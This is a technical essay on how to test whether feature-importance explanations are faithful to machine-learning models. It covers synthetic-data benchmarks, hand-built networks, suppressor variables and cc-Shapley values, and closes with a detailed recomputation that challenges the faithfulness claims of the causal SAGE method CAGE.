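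The truth about the model differs from the truth about the data in the case of the umbrella model, which ignores rain. A list that assigns all the importance to umbrellas is right about the model but wrong about why buses are late, so a test that takes its answers from the data would mark a faithful list as wrong. Testing faithfulness requires the truth about the model, but the truth about the data is easier to obtain because whoever writes the program that generates the data already knows it.

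### Generating data and training a model on it

In a popular design, the researcher draws thousands of rows from an SCM or a simpler data-generating rule, trains an ordinary model on them and compares the model's explanation with the process that generated the data. Breuer and colleagues, for example, tested CAGE on data from three SCMs. More than one ground truth is still possible. In the bus data, only rain causes lateness, but both columns are associated with it, so either rain alone or both columns could count as important.

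Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built synthetic image datasets for *XAI-TRIS*, each containing 40,000 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the simplest task, one class has a T-shaped figure near the top left corner, the other has an L-shaped figure near the bottom right, and the rest of each image is noise. The ground truth marks the pixels of both figures in every image, because a missing T is as informative as an L. They adjusted the noise until the trained classifiers averaged at least 80 per cent accuracy on the test images, and they explained only images that the classifiers had labelled correctly.

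Good accuracy shows that a model has found a rule that works, but not necessarily the planted one. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with objects in the centre and at the edge, both designed to be relevant to the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data while ignoring the central objects. An explanation that left those objects out would have been correct about the network, but scored as wrong against the planted rule.

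When an explanation disagrees with the key, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model. Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. Researchers still often assume that the model uses the features marked in the key. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests heat maps with geometric shapes on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It acknowledges that a model trained on real photographs may recognise a bird by the trees behind it, but considers it reasonable to assume that a model trained on the shapes uses the shapes. That may be so, but a network could recognise a square by its corners alone, as Zhang and colleagues note, and the key would still mark the whole square.

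The remedy is to test the trained model before testing the explanation. If someone removes the central objects and the predictions stay the same, the key is wrong for that model. Clark and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of the planted pixels. One of their measures allows for this by calculating the share of all importance that falls on the planted pixels $F^+$:

$$\text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F^+} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}.$$

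Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. An explanation can leave out planted pixels without penalty, but any credit it gives to other pixels counts against it. This is fair only if the model ignores those other pixels.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty about what a network has learned by not training it. They choose every weight themselves. Their main network finds the colour that covers the most pixels in an image, and its basic component recognises a whole number. With $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, the component is

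$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only if $x = N$. A pixel's colour consists of three numbers for red, green and blue. The detector for the colour $(R, G, B)$ is therefore

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

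A pixel that matches all three numbers gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a pixel that matches only two gives 0. Later layers count the ones. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half the parameters of a small standard image classifier, so methods that need a network's internals can run on it too.

Knowing a model's formula doesn't settle how much credit each input should get. The bus model is fully known, yet it has four defensible sets of scores. Zhang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by making the relevant pixels interchangeable. Adding or removing any one of them changes a count by exactly one, so they should all get the same score.

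They call a method faithful for a class of models if it reaches some minimum level of faithfulness on every model in the class. One failure therefore refutes the claim that a method is faithful for the class, but success on one model doesn't show that the method is faithful on the others. A failure on a hand-built network counts only if that network belongs to the class the method is meant for, and a defender of the method could object that training would never produce such a network.

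One version of the network has extra channels for unfamiliar inputs. They switch on for any colour outside the design and feed into the counting layers through random connections. If an explanation method replaces pixels with such a colour, the output changes for reasons unrelated to counting. Before blaming the method, the researcher has to decide whether the ground truth covers those inputs.

### Reading the answer off an additive model

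Some trained models are simple enough to provide their own answer key. An additive model has the form

$$f(x) = b + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d),$$

with a separate term for each feature. Linear regression is the simplest case. Rahnama surveys the usual ways of evaluating explanations and finds that only keys taken from interpretable models escape the blame problem. If training went badly, the terms still describe the model that came out of it.

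However, a term is a function, so it must be reduced to a number before it can be compared with an importance score. Suppose a model predicts $3x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 1. If importance is measured by the coefficients, $x_1$ is three times as important as $x_2$. But a change of one standard deviation moves the prediction by 0.3 for $x_1$ and by 1 for $x_2$, so by that measure $x_2$ is more than three times as important as $x_1$. A mismatch between the scores and the ground truth therefore means little unless both measure the same thing.

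The design also favours marginal removal. For an additive model, the Shapley value with marginal removal is exactly $g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$, the feature's own term minus its average. The design therefore determines the result of any comparison with conditional removal in advance, as in Janzing and colleagues' linear experiments.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe older benchmarks that use additive functions differently. The benchmark designers choose a function with known weights, label the data with its output, train a separate model on those labels and treat the weights as the ground truth. The weights are again a truth about the data, so someone has to check that the trained model learned the function.

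### Removing a part and recording the response

It is also possible to get the answers by experimenting on a trained model. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, drew cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The available variants allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 of these serve as species. For a trained classifier $f$, the true importance of part $j$ in an image $x$ is the fall in the output when the part disappears:

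$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $S_j$ is the set of pixels that make up the part. The program redraws the bird without its beak, so there is no grey patch to confuse the classifier.

The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts. When such a bird could belong to several species, its label gives each of them equal probability. The usual objection to erasure tests is that they give the model inputs unlike its training data, but that doesn't apply here because the training data already includes birds without beaks. A researcher who borrows the design should confirm that the model was trained on the altered inputs.

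Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes the model handles each part separately, which it may not. Suppose a classifier can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a ground-truth importance of zero even though the classifier relies on them.

A second check in *FunnyBirds* handles such cases better. For each species, Hesse and colleagues list the sets of parts sufficient to identify it, then measure how fully the explanation covers at least one of these sets. They derive the sets from the data rather than the model, so they exclude images that the model misclassifies.

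The formula for $g_j$ is itself an explanation method, leave-one-out, so a method that removes parts one by one will score perfectly by construction. Ju and colleagues found this circularity in tests on text. The "ground truth" is therefore a careful measurement of one kind of influence.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to silhouettes, time series and tables. They say that the key is valid however accurate the model is, and they apply it to a time-series classifier that is often wrong. They are right about this, because the key records what the model does, mistakes included. The size of the change still matters, as their design for tables shows. Its three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the label is positive when

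$$0.5 \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25 \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125 \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6.$$

The true importance of a feature is the change in the model's output when that feature falls by one step. If all three features equal 1, the sum is 0.875, and lowering one feature by a step hardly changes it. A model that has learned the rule well still predicts the same label with near certainty, so all three features get a true importance of about zero. Yet lowering $x_1$ to 0 would reduce the sum to 0.375 and reverse the label, while lowering either of the others to 0 would not. An explanation that ranks $x_1$ first is therefore sensible, but it would be marked wrong against this ground truth.

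### Planting a rule in real data

Artificial data may be too tidy to represent the data that people care about. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (*Data Staining*, 2020) start from real reviews of films, phones and books and change some of the labels. They pick two words at random, find every review that contains both, and give all of those reviews whichever label is rarer among them. In their illustration, every review that mentions cotton candy becomes positive, so a model trained on the new labels should classify a review that complains about cotton candy as positive. A faithful explanation should then include those two words.

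Before testing any explanation, they check that the model has learned the stain. On test reviews containing both words, its predictions must agree with the planted rule at least 90 per cent of the time, and on average they agreed 95 per cent of the time. They then explain the model's predictions on reviews whose labels the stain reversed, because the two words are the most likely reason for those predictions. An explanation's score is the share of the two words that appear among its few top-ranked words.

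Agreement on labels doesn't prove that the model uses those words. If another word always occurs with one of them, the model may use that word instead, and a correct explanation then gets a lower score. Sippy and colleagues acknowledge this and advise using the scores only to compare methods. They also repeat the procedure with different words so that unlucky choices average out.

Repeating the test with many stains helps only if dependent words affect all methods alike, and they may not. Suppose a stain depends on one of two perfectly correlated words, and the model is equally likely to use either. A method that reports only the word the model uses will find the planted word half the time, while a method that always reports both will have it in its top two every time. The second method is unfaithful to the model, but it will still score higher after a thousand stains. In the real reviews,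 the highest correlation between any two words was 0.62, so the bias was probably smaller there.

Logistic regression and decision trees have their own importance scores, and these always identified both planted words. This is good evidence that simple models learn the stain as intended, but weaker evidence that the opaque models the test is meant for do too.

### A feature that only cancels noise

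All the designs become harder to interpret when a feature helps a model without being related to the target. Such a feature is a suppressor variable. Suppose that $z$ is the quantity to predict and $d$ is noise, independent of $z$, and that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One instrument measures the two together, and the other measures only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

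The model makes no errors. On its own, $x_2$ contains no information about $z$, but the model needs it to remove $d$ from $x_1$. The scores below use squared loss and assume that $z$ and $d$ are normally distributed.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Retraining without the feature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, marginal removal | 1.13 | 0.80 |
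| SAGE, marginal removal | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional removal | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Shuffling $x_2$ replaces $d$ with an unrelated value $d'$. The prediction becomes $z + d - d'$, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 2.

For SAGE, always predicting the mean gives a loss of 1. With marginal removal, knowing only $x_1$ leads to the prediction $x_1$, which is off by $d$, so the loss is still 1 and $v(\{x_1\}) = 0$. Knowing only $x_2$ leads to the prediction $-x_2$, which has nothing to do with $z$. The loss rises to 2, so $v(\{x_2\}) = -1$. Knowing both removes the error, so $v(\{x_1, x_2\}) = 1$. The suppressor's score is

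$$\phi_{x_2} = \tfrac12(-1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.$$

With conditional removal, the best guess of $z$ from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, which halves the loss. The best guess from $x_2$ alone is 0, which leaves the loss unchanged. The score of $x_2$ is then $\tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - \tfrac12) = 0.25$.

The score under marginal removal is zero because a loss of 1 in one order cancels a gain of 1 in the other, not because SAGE has detected a suppressor. If the model subtracted only part of the noise, $f = x_1 - b\,x_2$, the score would be $b(1-b)$. This is 0 when the model ignores $x_2$, rises to 0.25 when it subtracts half of the noise, and returns to 0 for the perfect model, which uses $x_2$ the most. Permutation importance is $2b$, which grows with the model's use of $x_2$.

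With causal removal, the scores also depend on the causal graph. If $x_2$ is the source of the noise in $x_1$, setting $x_2$ also changes $x_1$, and each feature gets a SAGE score of 0.5. If $x_2$ is only a second measurement of a hidden source of that noise, setting it does not change $x_1$, and the scores are the same as with marginal removal. Two analysts with the same model and data could therefore report 0.5 and 0 for the suppressor.

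### Is it a mistake to credit a suppressor?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical version. A blood marker would identify a disease perfectly if its normal level did not differ between men and women. The disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex has a large influence on its output. A clinician who sees this may conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

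They write down both answer keys for the two-feature example. The set of features that influence the model is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, and the set associated with the target is $\{x_1\}$. They argue that an explanation method should name only features from the second set, because people who hear that a feature is important assume that it is related to the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this requirement the statistical association property:

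$$x_j \text{ gets a non-zero score} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are statistically dependent.}$$

They argue that without it, nobody can safely use importance scores to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new relationships or choose what to change in the world. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) accordingly call credit given to a suppressor a false positive and present a method for reducing such false positives.

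Many methods fail the requirement. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-class version of the example. Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP (with marginal or conditional removal) all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. Looking only at the top of the ranking doesn't help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that the usual faithfulness tests don't expose the problem either. Removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so methods that assign it importance score better on these tests.

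On the other view, the tests should do so. The model uses $x_2$, and $x_2$ clearly counts as important under Fisher and colleagues' definition, model reliance. If the second instrument breaks and always reads 0, the prediction becomes $x_1$ and the loss rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing the mean. An engineer who saw a score of zero for $x_2$ might not maintain that instrument.

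Haufe and colleagues also have a more fundamental reply than the clinician's misunderstanding. They ask in what sense the model "uses" $x_2$ when its output equals $z$, which is statistically independent of $x_2$. If $x_2$ is the source of the noise, changing it in the world changes $x_1$ by the same amount, and the output stays the same. Janzing's and Heskes's groups disagree about the same question.

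Both descriptions of the model are true. The output is independent of $x_2$ because the formula subtracts $x_2$. Without that feature in the formula, the output would be $x_1$, which has a correlation of 0.71 with $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues note that in hiring, a weight on a protected attribute may make the output independent of that attribute. An auditor who deleted the attribute because of its high score could create the dependence that the audit was supposed to prevent.

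If faithfulness means accuracy about what the model does, crediting $x_2$ is not an error. It becomes one when people present or read the score as showing that $x_2$ is related to the target. A poor result on a benchmark with suppressors is therefore evidence that a method misleads people about the data, but only weak evidence that it is unfaithful. Haufe and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that different users need different explanations. One of their examples is a developer who wants to find every feature a model uses in order to remove the rest.

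The association requirement also permits some mistakes about the model. Rain is associated with lateness, so an explanation of the umbrella model can assign importance to rain and still meet the requirement, even though the model does not use rain. One method that Wilming and colleagues favour scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to the suppressor, as they want, but for the umbrella model it gives 0.25 to both umbrellas and rain.

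The requirement can also rule out features that are clearly relevant. If the target is the exclusive-or of two coin tosses, for example, neither toss on its own is associated with it. Clark and colleagues' image benchmarks include an exclusive-or task in which no single pixel is informative about the class. They can mark the planted pixels as important only because their definition also includes features related to the target "by construction". In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues expected this problem with non-linear tasks and limited their claims to linear ones.

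Ewald and colleagues show that a non-zero permutation importance score implies an association with the target if the features are independent of one another *given the target*. The two sides would then agree about permutation importance. Ordinary independence isn't enough, as the coin tosses show. The condition fails in the suppressor example because, once $z$ is known, $x_1$ determines $d$.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread in real data, and mention age as a possible suppressor when a model uses blood pressure. The 2021 paper describes the practical effect as hard to estimate. Real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target, and the 2023 paper says the correct score is then unclear.

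An explanation may not show what role a feature plays. *Feature salience* (2026) uses the example of a watermark on a photograph. If the watermark appears mostly on pictures of one class, it indicates the label. If it appears equally on all classes but covers part of the object, a model may use it to subtract the watermark's effect from the picture. A heat map could highlight the watermark in both cases, and we could tell them apart only by knowing how the pictures were produced.

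### Shapley values with a causal context

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to give suppressors a score of zero without losing features that matter only in combination. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of about 10. Before the test, the chance of diabetes is 15 per cent. A reading of 125 makes diabetes almost certain if the patient ate nothing. After 60 grams of carbohydrate the chance is under 4 per cent, because breakfast accounts for most of the rise.

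Eating a large breakfast and having diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider. The two therefore become dependent once the glucose reading is known, and ordinary Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected people from diabetes.

The remedy is to treat the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. Martin and Haufe observe the former and set the latter by intervention:

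$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

The cc-Shapley value (cc stands for "causal context") averages these differences over all contexts $S$ with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer carries any information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. When glucose is the feature being scored and breakfast is the context, breakfast still helps to interpret the glucose reading, and glucose gets the credit for that. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the target in the causal graph scores zero. The two coin tosses cause the target, so they have open paths to it and keep their credit.

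They considered intervening on $X_j$ as well, which would be closer to what Heskes and colleagues do. But neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes, so both features would score zero and the explanation would be empty.

The cc-Shapley values no longer have to add up to the prediction's difference from the average. In the suppressor example with $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the features are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the prediction is 1 above average. Conditional Shapley values divide this difference into 1.25 for $x_1$ and −0.25 for $x_2$. The cc-Shapley values are 1.25 and 0, which add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

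The method also needs a causal graph with no hidden common causes, and it requires two fitted models for every feature and context. The number of contexts doubles with each added feature, and Martin and Haufe say the method doesn't scale in its present form.

The more important limit for testing faithfulness is that the formula contains the target $Y$ but no trained model $f$. On a wet day in the umbrella example, the cc-Shapley value is 0.5 for rain and 0.25 for umbrellas. These values would be the same whether a model used only the umbrella column, only the rain column, or neither.

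## Did causal knowledge make global explanations more faithful in the CAGE experiments?

Unlike cc-Shapley values, CAGE scores depend on a trained model as well as a causal graph. Breuer and colleagues presented the method at a conference on explainable AI in July 2024. They write in their abstract that the results suggest CAGE's explanations are "not only more intuitive but also more faithful" than those of earlier global methods. They support this with a theorem, three artificial datasets and one medical dataset.

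### How CAGE calculates a score

CAGE is SAGE with causal removal, so the value of a set of known features $S$ is

$$v_f(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],\, Y\big)\Big].$$

The minus sign gives a smaller loss a higher value. Shapley's formula then divides the total improvement, as in SAGE.

To draw the missing features without a complete causal graph, Breuer and colleagues use the rough causal order of groups that Heskes and colleagues proposed, known as a causal chain graph. The formula treats a group $\tau$ differently depending on whether its features share hidden causes or affect one another:

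$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{\tau \text{ with hidden causes}} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau)}) \prod_{\tau \text{ with mutual effects}} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau)}, X_{\tau \cap S}),$$

where $pa(\tau)$ is the set of features in earlier groups that affect $\tau$.

In the medical dataset, for example, the first group contains age, education, sex and the number of copies of the gene variant APOE4. The second contains only amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The third contains the protein phosphorylated tau and FDG, a measure of how much glucose the brain uses.

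Suppose we know a patient's amyloid beta and FDG. The program draws the features in the first group from the whole population, because they cause amyloid beta and setting it would not change them. It then draws tau to fit the known amyloid beta and the values just drawn for the first group. It does not use FDG to draw tau, because Breuer and colleagues assume that the two share a hidden cause. If they had assumed that FDG and tau affect each other, the program would use FDG as well.

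The full algorithm picks a random row and a random order of the features. It starts from the average prediction and reveals the features one at a time. At each step it fills in the missing features many times, averages the predictions and credits the new feature with the fall in loss. The final scores are averages over many rows and orders.

For a group with hidden causes, the published pseudocode draws each missing feature separately, but the formula draws them together. If FDG and tau are both missing, the pseudocode can therefore combine values that rarely occur in the same patient. This doesn't change the average prediction of a linear model, but it can change that of a neural network.

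CAGE and SAGE scores both add up to the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the full model, so causal knowledge can only change how that total is divided among the features.

Breuer and colleagues believe they are the first to bring causal knowledge into global Shapley explanations. That claim is too broad, although they are the first in the literature covered here to use SAGE with causal removal. Frye and colleagues calculated global asymmetric scores in 2019. Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup (2023) combined SAGE with causal structure learning in *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, though only to make SAGE faster.

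### What the theorem proves

According to the theorem, CAGE has four properties that make it "causally sound". These properties come from *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022), which is about measuring how much each cause contributes to an outcome $Y$.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perfect assignment | The scores add up to the total effect |
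| Causal irrelevance | A feature scores zero if setting it never changes the distribution of $Y$, whatever else we set |
| Causal symmetry | Two features that always have the same effect on $Y$ get the same score |
| Causal approximation | The scores of the features in $S$ add up to roughly the expected value of $Y$ after we set $S$ |

Jung and colleagues proved that only do-Shapley values, which explain the outcome itself, have all four properties. They add that their method also applies to a model if $Y$ is the model's output.

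In CAGE, $Y$ is the real target and $f$ is a model that may predict it wrongly. Breuer and colleagues rewrite the first property in terms of the loss but keep $Y$ in the other three. Their proof of causal irrelevance then assumes that a feature with no effect on $Y$ also has no effect on the model's average prediction, which may not be true. In the umbrella example, making people carry umbrellas never delays a bus, so umbrellas should score zero, but CAGE gives them half of the total for the model that uses the umbrella column.

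Causal symmetry has the same problem. If two features affect the target equally and a model uses only one of them, their CAGE scores differ.

As worded, the first two properties can contradict each other. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, neither breakfast nor blood glucose causes diabetes, so causal irrelevance requires both to score zero. But a model that uses them still predicts diabetes better than the average does, and perfect assignment requires the scores to add up to that improvement, so no method can satisfy both properties.

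When Martin and Haufe calculated the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues for this example, a large breakfast still counted as evidence against diabetes, as it had with conditional removal. They explain that a prediction is an effect of all the model's inputs, even when some of those inputs don't cause the target.

A method can assign zero importance to features that don't causally affect the real target, but only by describing the model less accurately. *Causal SHAP* (2025) describes a local method that multiplies each feature's contributions by its share of all the causal effects on the target. A feature with no causal path to the target therefore scores zero, even if the model relies on it. In the umbrella example, the only column the model uses would score zero.

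The units in the fourth property also don't match. For a bus model, the expected outcome is in minutes but CAGE scores are in squared minutes, so the scores can't approximate it. The proof instead supports the claim that they approximate $v_f(S)$.

The theorem holds if we replace $Y$ with the model's behaviour throughout. But it then restates general properties of Shapley values, and corresponding versions would hold for marginal or conditional removal. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think causal removal is more faithful.

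### Three artificial datasets

Breuer and colleagues generated data from three SCMs with normally distributed variables.

| Dataset | Relations between the features | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes | None | $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + \text{noise}$ |
| Markovian | $X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + \text{noise}$ | $Y = X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3 + \text{noise}$ |
| Mixed | $X_4 = X_1 + \text{noise}$, $\;X_2 = X_1 + X_4 + \text{noise}$ | $Y = 0.3X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4 + \text{noise}$ |

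The CAGE experiments used a linear regression and a small neural network, both trained on each dataset with the default settings of a standard software library. They compared the CAGE scores with ordinary SAGE scores.

The two methods agreed for the linear model of the first dataset. We would expect this because the features are independent and each should score exactly 1 under any removal rule.

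For the second dataset, SAGE gave $X_2$ the highest score and CAGE gave it the lowest. Breuer and colleagues say this is because $X_1$ and $X_3$ completely explain $X_2$. For the third dataset, features caused by other features lost credit under CAGE, and the independent feature $X_3$ kept its score. Breuer and colleagues observe that CAGE tends to credit root causes that have no direct influence on the target, such as $X_1$ in this dataset. They conclude that CAGE scores for linear models closely match the features' actual causal contributions.

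### What CAGE's definition gives for the second dataset

The paper reports these scores only as bar charts, but we can calculate the exact values ourselves from the definition. Our calculation assumes squared error and a linear regression that has found the true equation, $f = X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3$. The paper's appendix describes $X_3$ as $\mathcal{N}(0.5, 2)$. If the 2 is a standard deviation, the variances are 1 for $X_1$, 4 for $X_3$ and 1 for the noise in $X_2$.

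Let $a$ and $c$ be the distances of $X_1$ and $X_3$ from their means, and let $n$ be the noise in $X_2$. The distance of the prediction from its mean is then

$$a + 2(a + c + n) + c = 3a + 3c + 2n,$$

with a variance of $9 \cdot 1 + 9 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 1 = 49$. This is the total to divide. (The noise in $Y$ adds the same amount to every loss and cancels out.) The value of a set is 49 minus the average squared difference between the full prediction and the prediction with only that set known.

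If we know only $X_1$, marginal removal leaves $X_2$ at its average, so the prediction is $a$. The error is $2a + 3c + 2n$, with a mean square of 44, so the value is 5. Under causal removal, $X_2$ responds to $X_1$, so the prediction is $3a$. The error is then $3c + 2n$, with a mean square of 40, so the value is 9.

If we know only $X_2$, both rules predict $2(a + c + n)$, because setting an effect doesn't change its causes. The error is $a + c$, whose average square is 5, so the value is 44. Conditional removal does better, because a high $X_2$ suggests that $X_1$ and $X_3$ are also high. We can calculate the values for the other sets the same way.

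| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| $X_2$ | 44 | 48.2 | 44 |
| $X_3$ | 20 | 36 | 36 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 45 | 48.2 | 45 |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| $X_2, X_3$ | 48 | 48.5 | 48 |
| All three | 49 | 49 | 49 |

With three features, a feature comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and second after each of the others in a sixth. The CAGE score of $X_2$ is therefore

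$$\phi_{X_2} = \tfrac13 \cdot 44 + \tfrac16 (45 - 9) + \tfrac16 (48 - 36) + \tfrac13 (49 - 45) = 24.$$

The same steps give the other scores.

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (SAGE's usual algorithm) | 3 | 34 | 12 |
| Conditional (SAGE's definition) | 4.7 | 26.0 | 18.3 |
| Causal (CAGE's definition) | 5 | 24 | 20 |
| Asymmetric | 9 | 4 | 36 |

By CAGE's own definition, $X_2$ is the most important feature, but the reported ranking puts it last. Only the asymmetric values match that ranking. They are computed by always revealing $X_1$ and $X_3$ first, so $X_2$ gets credit only for its own noise, which contributes $49 - 45 = 4$.

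### Can the assumptions explain the difference?

The result is the same however we read the 2. If it is the variance of $X_3$, the total is 31 and the causal scores are 5, 16 and 10. $X_2$ still ranks first by these scores and last by the asymmetric scores, which are 9, 4 and 18.

The paper's text describes $X_2$ as fully determined by $X_1$ and $X_3$, although the appendix gives it noise. Without the noise, the causal scores are 5, 20 and 20, so $X_2$ ties for first place. The asymmetric score of $X_2$ is then exactly zero. This fits another remark in the paper, that a feature gets no importance if others explain it completely. (Without noise, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, but the set with the smallest sum of squares is again 1, 2 and 1.)

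Rescaling the features can't be the reason either. Covert and colleagues showed that SAGE scores stay the same under any reversible transformation of a feature, and this also holds for causal removal. A badly estimated coefficient is also unlikely to be the reason, because with 1,000 rows the standard error of the coefficient of $X_2$ would be about 0.03.

Another discrepancy is in the size of the scores. Breuer and colleagues say that CAGE tends to give smaller absolute scores than SAGE, and suggest that causal sampling may produce fewer outliers. For the medical data, they say that features that are effects lost more importance than the others, which implies that the others lost some too. But both methods divide the same total among the features, so positive scores can't all shrink. Asymmetric values also have this total, so accidentally restricting the feature orders wouldn't explain the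 discrepancy either.

The cause of these differences is unknown. Until someone finds it, the low rank of $X_2$ is not evidence about causal removal.

Breuer and colleagues also link that low rank to causal irrelevance, but $X_2$ is far from irrelevant, since raising it by 1 raises $Y$ by 2. This is the smallest effect per unit, because raising $X_1$ or $X_3$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 3, including the effect through $X_2$. If we instead raise each feature by one standard deviation, $Y$ rises by 3 for $X_1$, 4.9 for $X_2$ and 6 for $X_3$, so $X_1$ has the smallest effect. The true equations therefore don't settle whether $X_2$ should come last.

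The exact values also show that the causal graph matters little in this dataset. Accounting for dependence between features lowers the score of $X_2$ from 34 to 26, and adding the direction of cause and effect lowers it only to 24. Breuer and colleagues compare CAGE only with SAGE, whose scores for their linear models followed the coefficients, as marginal scores would. Their experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of causal knowledge from the benefit of accounting for dependence.

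### Credit for a feature the model ignores

In the third dataset, the direction matters more. Under the same assumptions, the model is $f = 0.3X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, which doesn't use $X_1$, and the total to divide among the features is 16.14.

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Conditional | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Causal | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
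| Asymmetric | 6.8 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

These causal scores match the pattern that Breuer and colleagues describe: $X_3$ keeps its score, $X_4$ loses some but not all of its credit, and $X_1$ gains. In the table, conditional removal raises the score of $X_2$ because $X_2$ is highly informative about $X_1$ and $X_4$, whereas causal removal lowers it. This gives an analyst who wants to credit indirect causes, but not their side effects, a reason to prefer CAGE to conditional removal.

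But is it faithful to give $X_1$ 18 per cent of the credit when the model ignores it? Raising $X_1$ by 1 in the world raises $X_4$ by 1 and $X_2$ by 2, which raises the prediction by 2.6, so the score describes a real dependence of the predictions on $X_1$. However, replacing the whole $X_1$ column with random numbers would not change any prediction. If measuring $X_1$ cost money, the model's owner could stop measuring it at no loss, but would learn this only from the marginal score of zero, not from the CAGE score.

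The marginal score is therefore the faithful description of what the model does with its inputs. The CAGE score also depends on the graph. Suppose an analyst believes that a hidden cause links $X_1$ and $X_4$, when in fact $X_1$ causes $X_4$. The CAGE score of $X_1$ then falls from 2.9 to 0.5, although the model and the data haven't changed.

CAGE could avoid much of the confusion by reporting direct and indirect effects separately, as Heskes and colleagues do. All of the credit for $X_1$ would then be shown as indirect.

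An explanation may also be able to credit related features without misdescribing the model, if the model itself uses those features. Chen and colleagues tried to recover the truly relevant genes from models of biological data. With marginal removal, they recovered more of these genes from a model that had learned to spread its weight over correlated features than from one that used as few features as possible. This approach needs no causal graph, but it works only if the analyst can choose the model, and it spreads weight by correlation instead of by cause.

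### Neural networks and the causal knowledge they may not use

The results for the neural networks were less clear. In the second dataset, CAGE lowered the score of $X_2$ but still gave it some importance. In the third, SAGE scores no longer followed the true equation, and CAGE gave $X_1$ only a small score. Breuer and colleagues suggest that the network could use only part of the causal information.

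More importantly, they later concede that neural networks and random forests learn statistical correlations, and that adding causal knowledge to an explanation "does not necessarily mean that the models actually rely on it". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the explanations are more faithful, since a faithful explanation has to describe what the model relies on.

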